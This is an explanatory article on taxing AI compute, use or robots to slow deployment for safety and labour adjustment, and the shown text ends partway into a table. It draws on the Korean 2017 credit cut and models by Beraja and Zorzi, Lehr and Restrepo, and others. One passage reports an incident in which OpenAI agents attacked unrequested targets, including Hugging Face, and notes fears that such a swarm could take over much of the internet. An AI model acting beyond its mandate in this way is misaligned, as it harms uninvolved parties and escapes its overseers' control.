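# Taxes as a Way to Slow AI Deployment for Safety

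## How a tax can slow a technology, and why anyone would want it to

An AI tax is a government charge on developing or using artificial intelligence. It might fall on the chips in a data centre, the processing power ("compute") that a company uses to develop and run its models, each answer a model gives a customer, or the profits of the companies involved. Many of the politicians who propose such taxes want the revenue. Some economists are interested because a tax would make AI more expensive and so slow its spread, giving lawmakers, safety researchers, employers and workers time to adapt. In 2026, deliberately slowing the development or spread of AI for this purpose, without stopping it, is called pacing.

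*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists three purposes of taxes: raising revenue, redistributing income and shaping behaviour. A government may tax AI for any of these purposes, and the purpose should determine the kind of tax. American fuel taxes, for example, raise revenue for highways. A tax on windfall profits would take money from the owners of AI companies without raising the price of a query, so it could fund retraining or cash transfers while leaving the pace of AI about the same. A tax can slow a technology only if it raises the cost of something people are still deciding whether to do.

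### From a tax to a higher price to less use

The economic case for taxing an activity to reduce it goes back to Arthur Pigou, who wrote about industrial smoke in 1920. A factory owner pays for coal and labour, but the neighbours are not compensated for the smoke. The harm to them is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others, so the owner makes only goods worth their full cost, including the harm from the smoke.

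A corrective tax on AI is hard to set because nobody can say with much confidence how much harm one more training run does to the public. Faivre and Cen count missing information of this sort among the main objections to corrective taxes. A pacing tax doesn't require an estimate of that harm if the government chooses the rate based on the delay it is likely to produce. But the government then gives up the assurance, which Pigou's rule provides, that the tax prevents more harm than it causes.

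A tax base is what the government measures and taxes, and firms respond to it regardless of what legislators intended. For example, Faivre and Cen write that taxing the electricity data centres use encourages them to use less, while taxing the grid capacity they reserve encourages them to keep their demand steady. A company that learns to produce the same answers with less electricity will pay less electricity tax, and AI will spread as fast as before.

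The form of the tax rate matters a good deal for a product whose price is falling. A percentage (*ad valorem*) tax is a share of the price, while a per-unit tax is a fixed sum on each unit. Sellers usually price the use of language models by the token, a small piece of text that the models read or write. If a million tokens cost $5, a 20% tax and a tax of $1 per million tokens both add $1. If the pre-tax price drops to $1, the percentage tax adds 20 cents, while the per-unit tax still adds $1 and doubles what the buyer pays.

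How far use falls depends on its elasticity, the percentage fall in use that follows a one per cent rise in price. If a 20% tax raises the price to buyers by the full 20%, use falls by about 9% with an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 31% with an elasticity of 2. (The new level of use is the old level times 1.2 raised to the power of minus the elasticity.) Elasticity is likely to be low where a firm has already rebuilt its work around a model and would find it costly to go back, and high where a cheap substitute is available, such as a search engine, an untaxed model or a person.

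Sellers may pass only part of the tax on to buyers, and the share they pass on is called the pass-through. If sellers absorb half of the 20%, the price rises by only 10%, and the two falls in use shrink to about 5% and 17%. Faivre and Cen argue that a corrective tax often works by raising prices, in reply to the common complaint that companies will pass new taxes on to their customers. If an AI company absorbs the tax to keep its customers, their price doesn't rise and the tax doesn't slow their use, although the company has less left to spend on research.

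Lower use also differs from slower growth. If the price of an AI service halves every year and price alone determines how fast it spreads, a 20% tax delays every stage of its spread by about three months, the time the falling price takes to cancel the tax. The delay is the same at any elasticity of demand. A one-year delay would require a 100% tax, and a two-year delay a 300% tax. A per-unit tax would slow adoption more under these conditions, because the buyer's price can never drop below the tax. Real adoption also depends on habits, contracts and what the models can do, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that the tax rates politicians find comfortable would delay adoption by months.

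### Slowing and revenue pull apart

The best-known objection to taxing AI is that the tax's two objectives, slowing adoption and raising revenue, work against each other. Gordon and Patel made this argument in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written in August 2026 for the Tax Policy Center, a joint venture of the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution. They argue that a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI also shrinks its own base and gives up economic growth, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down.

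The table below gives rough numbers for this. It assumes that buyers bear the whole tax and that elasticity is the same at every price. Revenue is given as a percentage of what buyers spent on the service before the tax, and the delay assumes, as above, that the price halves every year.

| Tax rate | Delay | Fall in use, elasticity 0.5 | Revenue, elasticity 0.5 | Fall in use, elasticity 2 | Revenue, elasticity 2 |
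|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 months | 9% | 18% | 31% | 14% |
| 100% | 1 year | 29% | 71% | 75% | 25% |
| 300% | 2 years | 50% | 150% | 94% | 19% |

When use is elastic, Gordon and Patel are right that slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue. Revenue peaks at a tax of 100%, and higher rates bring in less. When use is inelastic, the conflict is milder than they suggest, because a higher rate both slows AI further and raises more money, though even a 300% tax only halves use.

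Gordon and Patel judge a tax on AI by how much it would help the federal budget. The Congressional Budget Office projects that US federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056, and the most optimistic AI scenario they cite would still leave it near 126%. No narrow tax on AI would close that gap, and they would rather see the United States tax income from capital properly. This argument about revenue is hard to fault, but someone who wants a pacing tax can accept all of it. If the tax is meant to reduce the amount of AI for a while, falling receipts would be a sign of success, and a tax that worked perfectly might collect very little.

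Falling receipts could also mean that the tax has failed. Gordon and Patel observe that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training grows more efficient. The developer then reaches the same capability with less taxed compute, and the government loses revenue without slowing AI. The same happens when work moves to a country without the tax. Anyone judging a pacing tax would have to look at what AI systems can do and how widely people use them, because receipts can fall whether or not the tax is working.

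Another worry is that a government used to the revenue will hesitate to set a rate high enough to cut it off. A proposal by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, partly avoids this problem. In a 2026 op-ed in The American Prospect, he argued for an AI tax that would pay for new jobs as fast as AI eliminates old ones, with the government adjusting the rate to meet that goal. Casar answers the complaint that this might slow adoption by calling the slowing "a feature as much as a bug". If the tax does slow adoption, fewer people lose their jobs and the program needs less money, so lost revenue is less of a problem than it would be for a tax that has to fund the general budget.

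The other half of Gordon and Patel's objection, lost growth, applies fully to a pacing tax. Slowing AI delays new medicines and productivity gains, and the case for doing it depends on how people would use the extra time.

### What the time would be for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Amodei now thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on safety work.

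Amodei is worried about catastrophes in which people lose control of AI systems or use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Much of the essay's evidence comes from an incident in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could, within six to twelve months, take over much of the internet.

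A second reason for delay is that people discover many harms only after a technology is in use, and they need time to respond. The policy writer Anton Leicht points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that oversight by trial and correction fails when passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models lasts. Defenders against hacking have the same problem if they are still adapting to one powerful model when a freely downloadable equivalent arrives. A harm is also easier to undo if it comes to light while few people depend on the product. This argument doesn't require a particular forecast of disaster, so it may be easier to accept. It does require institutions that will learn something during the delay, and the slowness Leicht describes is also a reason to doubt that legislatures will.

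The remaining reason is to give workers and institutions more time to adjust as AI displaces jobs. Workers retrain, move and retire over years, and schools and unemployment insurance also change slowly. If AI displaces the same number of people over fifteen years instead of five, more of the change can happen through retirement and new hiring rather than layoffs. The Bloomberg editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) accepts that the challenge is real but rejects a tax as a futile attempt to hold back change.

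Some of these reasons call for slowing development, and others for slowing deployment. Development is the building of new and more capable models. Deployment is the use of trained models in firms, services and households. A government can slow either one and leave the other alone, or even speed it up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, includes the option of a temporary pause on new capabilities, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on inference (running finished models). Development would stop for a time, but customers would have more AI available than before, so workers whose jobs were at risk would gain nothing.

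A tax on customers' use has the opposite gap, because it slows the replacement of workers but reaches research only indirectly, by reducing the income that funds it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI model, so a tax on what the company sells would not have applied to them. A June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, draws roughly the same distinction. For mass unemployment, it recommends a tax on the deployment of powerful systems. For broader harms that grow smoothly with capability, it recommends a rising tax on R&D compute, the compute a developer uses for experiments and training. For dangers that could arrive suddenly, it prefers a legal limit on the quantity, because companies can pay a tax and carry on.

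### Who is asking for a brake

Simon Johnson of MIT, a Nobel laureate, is the best-known economist to support a tax as a way to slow automation. He commented for the Wall Street Journal's article of 6 May 2026, *What Is a 'Compute Tax' and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes such taxes, quotes him as calling a tax on compute "a sensible policy lever to consider" for this purpose. His endorsement is cautious and concerns jobs, not catastrophe. The economist Anton Korinek told the same newspaper that the idea had moved from very select circles into the mainstream within about three months.

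Critics mostly accept that a compute tax would slow AI deployment. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht agrees with Johnson that the tax would slow automation and asks why anyone should want that. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, predicts that higher costs would fall hardest on small firms and hold back useful work in drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection, while investment moved abroad. Critics and supporters mainly dispute whether the delay is worth having, and whether one country's tax would delay AI anywhere else.

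In 2026, the loudest calls for slowing AI have come from the people who build it, but they have asked for instruments other than a tax. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter does not mention a tax, though its wording does not exclude one.

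Amodei's September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. None of these steps or principles is a tax. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's separate plan for economic disruption does include tax incentives, along with wage insurance and a larger safety net, but these measures would cushion the effects of AI without slowing it.

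A tax would have some advantages over the instruments these texts prefer. The staff letter says that competition keeps each company from slowing by itself, and a tax on every company in a country would ease that pressure, at least inside the country. Faivre and Cen add that firms already know how to file taxes and governments know how to audit them, and that the US Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other laws need more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's plan, arguing that evaluators who work inside a company without state authority will end up serving the company. Tax inspectors would have that authority, but checking how much compute a firm has reported would tell them very little about whether its models are safe.

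## The robot-tax debate and South Korea's 2017 reform

The idea of taxing a technology to slow it reached a wide public in February 2017, when Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, called for a tax on robots. In an interview for Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*, he gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year and pays tax on that income. If a robot does the same job, he argued, its owner or maker should pay a similar amount of tax. Morris (2017) reported that the revenue would fund retraining for drivers, cashiers and factory workers, preparing them for work in which people remain vital, such as health care and education.

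Gates wanted a robot tax to slow automation as well as raise revenue. The World Economic Forum (2017) quotes him as saying that governments should be willing to raise taxes "and even slow down the speed" of automation. He expected machines to become good enough to replace people in many occupations at about the same time, which would make the job losses harder to manage.

Gates didn't name a rate, but his example implies a high one. In 2017, a single American earning $50,000 owed about $5,600 in federal income tax, and the worker and employer together owed another $7,650 in payroll taxes. The tax on a robot that replaced this worker would therefore be about $13,000 a year. An ordinary industrial robot made in South Korea cost about $22,000 at the time, so the tax would have exceeded the price of the machine within two years. Gates spoke of slowing adoption "somewhat", but a tax of that size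 would have stopped many purchases.

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied in a newspaper column the next month. He asked why anyone would single out robots, when airport check-in kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also let fewer people do more work. He added that a robot tax would shrink the economy and push production abroad. In *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs*, Bessen and Cianciolo (2017) argued that there was no problem to solve.

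Summers's question about robots is mainly an objection to taxing some labour-saving machines and not others. A supporter of pacing could accept some unequal treatment, because a tax can slow automation without covering every such machine. But if it covers only robots, firms will automate with kiosks and software instead, and the tax will change the kind of automation more than its speed.

The European Parliament had already turned the idea down. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had drafted a resolution on robots that raised the possibility of taxing their owners to support displaced workers. On 16 February 2017, the day before Quartz published the interview, members dropped the tax and adopted the rest, including a call for EU-wide rules on who is liable when a robot causes harm. Andrus Ansip, the European commissioner for digital policy, also opposed a robot tax. He warned that technology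 companies would leave any place that adopted one.

### What counts as a robot

A robot tax needs a rule for telling robots from other machines. The International Federation of Robotics, which publishes the standard statistics, counts reprogrammable manipulators that can move along at least three axes. This definition includes a welding arm but excludes a self-service checkout and a payroll program, although either may have replaced more people than the arm.

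Korean law uses a different definition. The country's statute on intelligent robots, as quoted by the Korean free-market institute CFE (2022), defines them as machines that sense their surroundings, judge the situation and move on their own, and it includes the software they need to run. A driverless warehouse cart would meet this definition even though it has no arm, while an old welding arm that repeats a fixed path might not. A chatbot that replaces call-centre workers has no moving parts, so it falls outside both definitions.

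Counting robots is also difficult. If one controller runs six arms, a tax office could count one robot or six, and a manufacturer would build whichever version was taxed less. A tax on the purchase price avoids this problem, but it gives sellers a reason to charge less for the arm and more for untaxed installation, software and maintenance.

Gates's proposal ties the tax to the worker rather than the machine, so the difficulty is working out how many workers were replaced. When a factory buys robots and dismisses forty welders, the tax office can count the welders. A new factory that opens with robots has dismissed nobody, so the office would have to guess how many people it would otherwise have hired. Many machines also help workers rather than replace them. If a lifting device lets one person fit as many car doors as two people used to, the firm and the tax office can disagree about whether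 it helps the worker who stays or replaces the one who left.

Faivre and Cen expect these problems to be worse for AI, because AI systems are intangible and are built into many other products. Firms could relabel a system or change its design slightly to fall outside a legal definition while keeping most of its functions.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea's 2017 reform, which newspapers called the first robot tax, avoided most of these difficulties because it reduced an existing tax credit instead of creating a new tax. The credit had long let companies subtract part of the cost of automation equipment from their corporate tax bills. In August 2017, President Moon Jae-in's government announced that it would reduce the credit for all but small firms, starting with the 2018 tax year. Tech Wire Asia's *South Korea first in world to adopt ‘robot tax’* presented the cut as an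 effort to soften the effects of robots on workers.

The main evaluation is a chapter that Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, wrote with four co-authors. It gives these rates, as a share of what the equipment cost:

| Size of firm | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

A medium-sized firm that spent $100,000 on automation thus received a credit of $3,000 instead of $5,000. A firm counted as small if it had assets below 500 billion won (about $450 million), had sales below a ceiling that varied by industry, and was independent. A small subsidiary of a large business group therefore lost part of its credit, as its parent did.

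The cut was not meant to slow automation. Moon took office in May 2017 promising to reduce inequality and make taxes fairer, and his government trimmed many tax breaks for big companies. For this reason, CFE calls the robot-tax label a misunderstanding. The credit's coverage supports CFE's view, since besides robots it applied to design workstations, printers, modems, air compressors, automatic warehouses, equipment for etching silicon wafers and machines for spinning synthetic fibre. Still, the cut made robots more expensive for some firms and not for others, so economists could study it as if it were a small robot tax.

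### Fewer robots, and a few more jobs

Braun and her co-authors compared robot installations in Korean and Japanese industries from 2014 to 2021. Both countries use robots heavily and have similar incomes, and their installations followed parallel paths before 2018. After the reform, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year (28% in the chapter's introduction) than the comparison with Japan would predict. If that drop lasted, Korea would need a little over fourteen years to install the robots it would otherwise have installed in ten.

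This effect is remarkably large for such a small change in price. Reducing a credit from 5% to 3% raises the net cost of a robot by about 2%. A 30% drop in purchases implies a price elasticity of about 17, whereas even very price-sensitive products rarely exceed 2 or 3. ITIF (2026), which cites the study as a warning against robot taxes, gives the old and new rates for large firms as 7% and 3%, which makes the response look less extreme than it was.

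Braun defends the size of the effect by pointing to other research on tax breaks for investment. One study she cites found that investment fell 17% to 20% when a government stopped letting firms write off 40% of an asset's cost at once. She calculates that such a write-off is worth slightly less to a firm than the two points Korea took away. Investment seems to respond strongly to tax breaks, though the Korean estimate is high even by this standard.

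The credit may explain only part of the drop. The new government also cut research credits for large firms and raised other taxes, and Braun acknowledges that the change of political direction probably affected what companies expected from later policy. Japan is an uncertain comparison because its installations swing widely from year to year. Repeating the comparison with a different statistical method gave a drop of 547 robots per industry and year, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Kang, Lee and Quach's 2024 study of the same reform, which Braun summarises, found in tax records that only about a quarter of large firms claimed the credit.

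A second test compared industries within Korea. Those in which more firms lost part of their credit cut back more on robots, and installations in the most exposed industries fell by about 76% relative to the least exposed ones after the reform. A 2% price rise seems unlikely to have caused this alone. The direction of the effect is well supported, since it appears in both comparisons, but anyone planning a tax on AI shouldn't count on a response this large.

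The authors also used company accounts to compare affected firms with similar unaffected ones. The accounts don't list robots separately, so they measured all investment in fixed assets. At affected firms, this investment fell by about 3% of total assets, a large drop given that the average firm in the sample invested only 6%. Nearly all of the drop came from firms that, judging by their size and age, probably had trouble borrowing. Firms with easier access to money invested as much as before but seem to have bought other assets. The sample leaves out companies with operating profits above 300 billion won, because their corporate tax rate rose in the same year, so these results may not hold for the largest manufacturers. This is a serious gap because Jeong and Jo found in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages* that robot and AI use in Korean manufacturing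 is concentrated in large electronics and car firms.

The results for jobs are weaker. Employment rose by 2% across all affected firms, too little to distinguish from chance. It rose by about 4% at firms with easy access to money, but their total wage bill barely changed, so the new jobs were probably low-paid. Kang, Lee and Quach found something similar among mid-sized firms, where employment rose by 3.8% and average earnings fell. An earlier version of the Braun chapter, by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, reported higher employment across affected firms, but the 2026 version does not repeat that finding.

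*Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) studied a Japanese tax break that made robots cheaper. Eligible firms bought more of them, and one to three years later the adopters had more employees and higher sales. This finding and the Korean one could both be right. A firm that automates can grow by taking customers from competitors, who then let people go, and a study of individual firms will measure that growth without linking it to the job losses elsewhere. Neither country's evidence settles whether slowing robot adoption saves jobs in the economy as a whole.

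The most surprising Korean result is that firms with easy access to money did better after the reform. Their sales rose by about 6% and their operating profits by almost a fifth, compared with similar unaffected firms. Braun argues that the old tax credit had encouraged them to buy robots they didn't need. South Korea had 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2021, about seven times the world average, so the last few robots may well have added little. She warns that countries with fewer robots might not get the same benefit. The firms that struggled to borrow invested less and gained nothing in return.

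Korean opponents of new taxes want to increase tax credits for investment instead. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2025) calls for a credit of 10% for ordinary firms of every size and 25% for strategic technologies, with the resulting tax revenue going to education and retraining. It argues that delaying automation would make Korean firms less competitive without protecting jobs.

### Tax codes that favour machines

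South Korea slowed the adoption of robots by cutting a tax break, and other countries may have similar tax breaks they could cut. In the United States, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo found that labour is taxed at 25.5% to 33.5%, while software and equipment are taxed at about 5%, according to BU Today, which interviewed Restrepo. They calculated that removing this bias could raise US employment by up to 6%.

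Such a gap can lead to too much automation. Suppose a job costs an employer $100 a day, of which the worker keeps $70 and the government takes $30. A machine can do the same work for $90 a day, including $5 in tax. The employer saves $10 by buying the machine, but the economy spends $85 worth of resources to replace work that someone was willing to do for $70. Restrepo's preferred remedy includes a stiff tax on robot purchases. Economists have since built formal models of how high such a tax should be.

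Part of the US gap comes from depreciation rules, which determine how quickly a firm can deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable income. A deduction today is worth more than the same deduction in five years. A 2017 law at first let firms deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they bought it. The share they could deduct that year then began to shrink and would have reached zero in 2027. A tax law passed in July 2025 permanently restored the full first-year deduction. It also let firms immediately deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development.

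For a machine that a firm would otherwise write off over five years, immediate deduction is worth roughly 2% of the price, assuming the 21% federal corporate tax rate and 5% interest. South Korea took away about as much in 2018. If American firms are even roughly as sensitive to the change as Korean ones, returning to gradual deductions would noticeably slow their purchases.

Defenders of the immediate write-off deny that it favours machines. Firms have always deducted wages in the year they pay them, so defenders argue that making firms spread the cost of a machine over several years puts machines at a disadvantage, and that the 2025 law merely removed it. They are right about the corporate tax, but wages are also subject to payroll tax and the worker's income tax, and the gap that Acemoglu and his co-authors measured comes largely from these. The dispute is therefore partly about which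 taxes to count. A government could also narrow the gap by cutting payroll taxes, which would make workers cheaper without making machines more expensive.

The tilt may not be universal either. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, studied nineteen European countries and found no evidence that tax changes had driven excessive automation. In most of these countries, average tax rates on labour and capital had changed little over the preceding decade. This is good evidence against a growing tilt, but a constant gap can still favour machines. Hötte and her co-authors add that their tax rates are not directly comparable with the American estimates.

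Reducing a subsidy is an easier way to slow automation than introducing a robot tax, because it is simpler to administer. Firms claiming a tax credit have to show that their equipment qualifies, while firms facing a robot tax would try to show that theirs isn't covered. With a credit, the tax office doesn't have to look for undeclared robots, and the list of eligible equipment already exists.

But a government can cut a tax credit only to zero, and after 2018 the credit for large Korean firms was already down to 1%. The method is also a poor fit for much of today's AI. A company that replaces its clerks with a subscription to a language model buys no equipment, so it claims no investment credit. The owner of the data centre gets the write-off, and reducing it would affect the company only if the subscription price rose.

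### Paying employers to keep people

A government can also make it cheaper to keep workers, rather than making machines more expensive. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, along with wage insurance, training grants and better matching of workers to jobs. He thinks policy can give society more time by "slowing down job loss", and that governments should accept the resulting inefficiency because AI's productivity gains are likely to make up for it.

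A company could use AI in every department and still collect a retention incentive, provided that it found other work for its staff. For someone who wants time for workers to adjust, this is an advantage over a robot tax because it doesn't delay the benefits of AI. But the incentive does almost nothing to provide more time for making AI systems safer.

The main weakness of a tax credit for each remaining worker is that it pays for jobs that were never in danger. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees plans to dismiss 100 of them, and a credit of $5,000 per remaining worker persuades it to dismiss only 50. The government then pays $4.75 million to save 50 jobs, or $95,000 for each. The government could pay only firms that are likely to cut staff, but every firm would then have a reason to announce layoffs. A new company that relies on AI from the start and hires hardly anyone gets no credit,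 but it can still take business from the firms that kept their workers.

South Korea also gives employers a tax credit for employment, and according to KPMG, its rules changed for tax years from 2026. Under the old rules, a firm that cut its workforce had to repay earlier credits and could not claim new ones. The new rules drop the repayment and instead give larger credits to employers who keep people longer. This is more generous to employers but probably discourages layoffs less in a crisis, because a struggling firm that cuts staff now gives up future credits instead of having to return money it has already spent.

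## Economic models of a temporary automation tax

The standard case against a robot tax rests on a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. Under certain conditions, a government should tax what people buy or earn rather than the inputs firms use, even if it needs revenue and all its other taxes distort people's choices. Robots, software and AI services are all inputs, so anyone who wants to tax them has to explain which of the conditions fails. Economists have built several models in which one of them fails, and in most of these the best policy is a tax that phases out as workers adjust.

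### Why economists leave inputs untaxed

Suppose a mill can weave a roll of cloth by hand in ten hours. With a loom, the weaving takes six hours, but building the loom takes someone else three, for a total of nine. If the government taxes looms by more than a third, the loom costs the mill more than the four hours of labour it saves, and the mill goes back to weaving by hand. The same labour now produces less cloth, and the government collects nothing because nobody buys looms. A tax on the finished cloth would raise money without changing how the mill makes it. The loom tax prevents what economists call production efficiency, which means that an economy can't make more of one thing without making less of another.

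The theorem's most demanding condition concerns the government's other taxes. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) explains that the government must be able to tax each kind of labour at its own rate. If robots hurt welders and help engineers, it has to be able to tax a welder less than an engineer who earns the same amount. The theorem also requires competitive markets without externalities, free access to borrowing and insurance, and no untaxed pure profits. No real economy meets all of these conditions, so the practical question is how large a tax each failure justifies, and for how long.

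### Workers who cannot change occupation

Rebelo and his co-authors drop the condition about separate tax rates. Their model has routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government sees what people earn but not which kind of work they could do, so everyone faces the same income tax schedule.

This limits how much the government can help routine workers. Suppose they earn $25 an hour, or $50,000 for 2,000 hours, while non-routine workers earn $40 an hour. A non-routine worker could make the same $50,000 in 1,250 hours. If the government is generous to people on that income, some non-routine workers will cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the wage gap. If wages were $26 and $39, a non-routine worker would need 1,333 hours to match a routine worker's income, so cutting hours would be less attractive and the government could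 be more generous.

People in the model choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. The tax is meant to help those who chose routine work before robots became cheap. In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best tax is 5.1% of a robot's price in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next decade and 0.6% in the third. It then drops to zero because the workers it was meant to help have retired. Younger people can still choose non-routine work, and the government would rather encourage that than protect routine wages.

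The average gain is small, equal to a 0.21% rise in consumption. But older routine workers gain as much as 2.2%, and non-routine workers of the same generations lose about as much.

Rebelo and colleagues also tried a case in which robot prices fall as fast as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015. The best tax starts a little higher, at 5.7%, but falls to 0.2% in the second decade and zero in the third. Once robots are very cheap, discouraging their use wastes more output, and routine workers work so few hours that raising their wages does little for them. The model therefore doesn't justify a long slowdown of a fast-moving technology.

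The plan also works only if people believe the tax will end, and that promise is hard to keep. In every later decade, some routine workers will be too old to switch occupations, and a government that cares about them will be tempted to tax robots again. If students expect this, fewer will train for non-routine work, and the next government will face a larger group that needs help.

*Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) concludes that the best speed of automation is slower when the workers losing their jobs are older, even if the institutions meant to help them are just as good. Older workers who lose their jobs are more likely to give up looking and less likely to finish retraining, and fast automation overloads those institutions.

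### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) makes a case for slowing automation that doesn't depend on wanting to reduce inequality. Its model does not assume that people can borrow freely. A clerk who loses a $50,000 job to software might live on $30,000 for a few years while retraining and then earn $45,000. She would like to borrow against her later income, but no bank will lend to her, so an extra $1,000 is worth far more to her now than in ten years.

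A firm needs money now less urgently than the worker whose job it automates. At an interest rate of 2%, the firm values a dollar of profit ten years from now at about 82 cents today, while the worker might value it at 50 cents. The firm therefore pays for automation now to get profits later, which lowers workers' pay in the years when they most need the money. A tax on automation leads the firm to delay this investment.

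Beraja and Zorzi stress in their January 2022 draft that such a tax need not sacrifice production efficiency, provided that the government can also influence how workers move between jobs. Output this year and output in ten years are different goods, and the tax gives the economy more output now and less later, without waste.

In a model fitted to the decline of routine work in the United States since 1980, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without a tax and 22 years with the best tax. That tax starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25.

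These figures are much smaller than those that first drew attention to the work. In 2022, Dartmouth's *Study: Slowing Down Automation May Have Economic Benefits* said that the government should halve the speed of automation, and it gave the same large estimate of the benefit as the abstract of Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper.

| | 2022 version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended slowdown | 50% | About 27% |
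| Length of the tax | About 40 years | About 25 years |
| Gain, as a rise in consumption | 4% | 0.20% |

The argument survived peer review, but the estimated gain fell to a twentieth of its original size. A revised result has replaced the earlier half-speed figure.

Even the smaller gain leaves some people worse off. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Beraja and Zorzi also calculate that helping the first group with wage supplements instead would cost an average of about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion in all. Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for the existing program for workers who lose jobs to trade. A tax looks cheap by comparison, but the $1.1 trillion would be a transfer to workers, not a loss to the economy, and the hard part would be raising it.

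Most governments subsidise investment, and Beraja and Zorzi write that temporarily lowering those subsidies, as South Korea did when it cut its tax credit, would have the same effect as a new tax.

The gains in their model are larger when the wage gap between automated and other occupations grows faster than it did after 1980. This matters for AI, which could displace people much faster than industrial robots did. But they report the larger gain only as a side result and give no corresponding tax rate.

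### Slower adoption without slower research

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) model how fast new machines should spread. Workers in the model are identical until a technology disrupts some of their jobs. The tax is needed only because the government can't send money just to the people whose jobs were disrupted. It can raise benefits for everyone on a low income, but it can't easily tell those people from others who lost work for ordinary reasons.

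How long the tax should last depends mainly on how quickly people leave disrupted jobs. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of American routine workers left those jobs each year. At that rate, about a quarter leave within ten years, and half leave in almost 26 years. Affected workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and took until about 2025 to recover.

For this episode, Lehr and Restrepo calculate an optimal tax of 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 on their fastest schedule. Automation left the affected workers 1% to 3% worse off, but with the tax they would have broken even or gained up to 1%. The tax should be higher if people have to cut their spending sharply while they look for new work, and should end sooner if it persuades people to stay in jobs with no future. Lehr and Restrepo leave out the possibility that firms learn from one another's early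 use of a technology, which would be a reason to subsidise it and would offset part of the tax.

The most important result for pacing is that a tax on using a technology has different economic effects from slower progress in developing it. Suppose a worker does a job for $100. If a machine can do it for $98, a 5% tax stops the firm from buying the machine, and the economy loses only $2. If a machine can do it for $50, the firm buys it anyway and pays $2.50 in tax, which the government can spend. If slower research makes that second machine cost $52.50 instead, the firm pays the same amount, but nobody receives the extra $2.50.

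A small tax therefore mainly discourages automation that was barely worthwhile, while slower research makes even the most useful automation more expensive. Lehr and Restrepo find that faster progress is always good when the best taxes are in place. Without any tax, faster progress could in principle be good or bad, but they estimate that slower progress would have brought no benefit in the cases of routine jobs and competition from Chinese imports. Their case is therefore for slowing deployment, not development.

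Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also conclude that technological progress is always welcome, although their concern is lasting inequality rather than a difficult transition. If robots lower wages at the bottom relative to the top, a robot tax reduces inequality before income tax is applied. They estimate the best rate at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* Werning said they had expected that the tax might be large.

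This argument doesn't imply that the tax should be temporary, since the inequality doesn't end when workers find new jobs. But Costinot and Werning show that the best tax rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. The rate depends on how much one more robot would add to inequality, and that effect can shrink over time.

### Small taxes and fast-falling prices

The best tax rates in these four models are all 10% or less. The table shows how long each model's highest rate would delay the spread of an AI service if its price halved every year and price alone determined how fast it spread.

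| Reason for the tax | Highest main estimate | How long it lasts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
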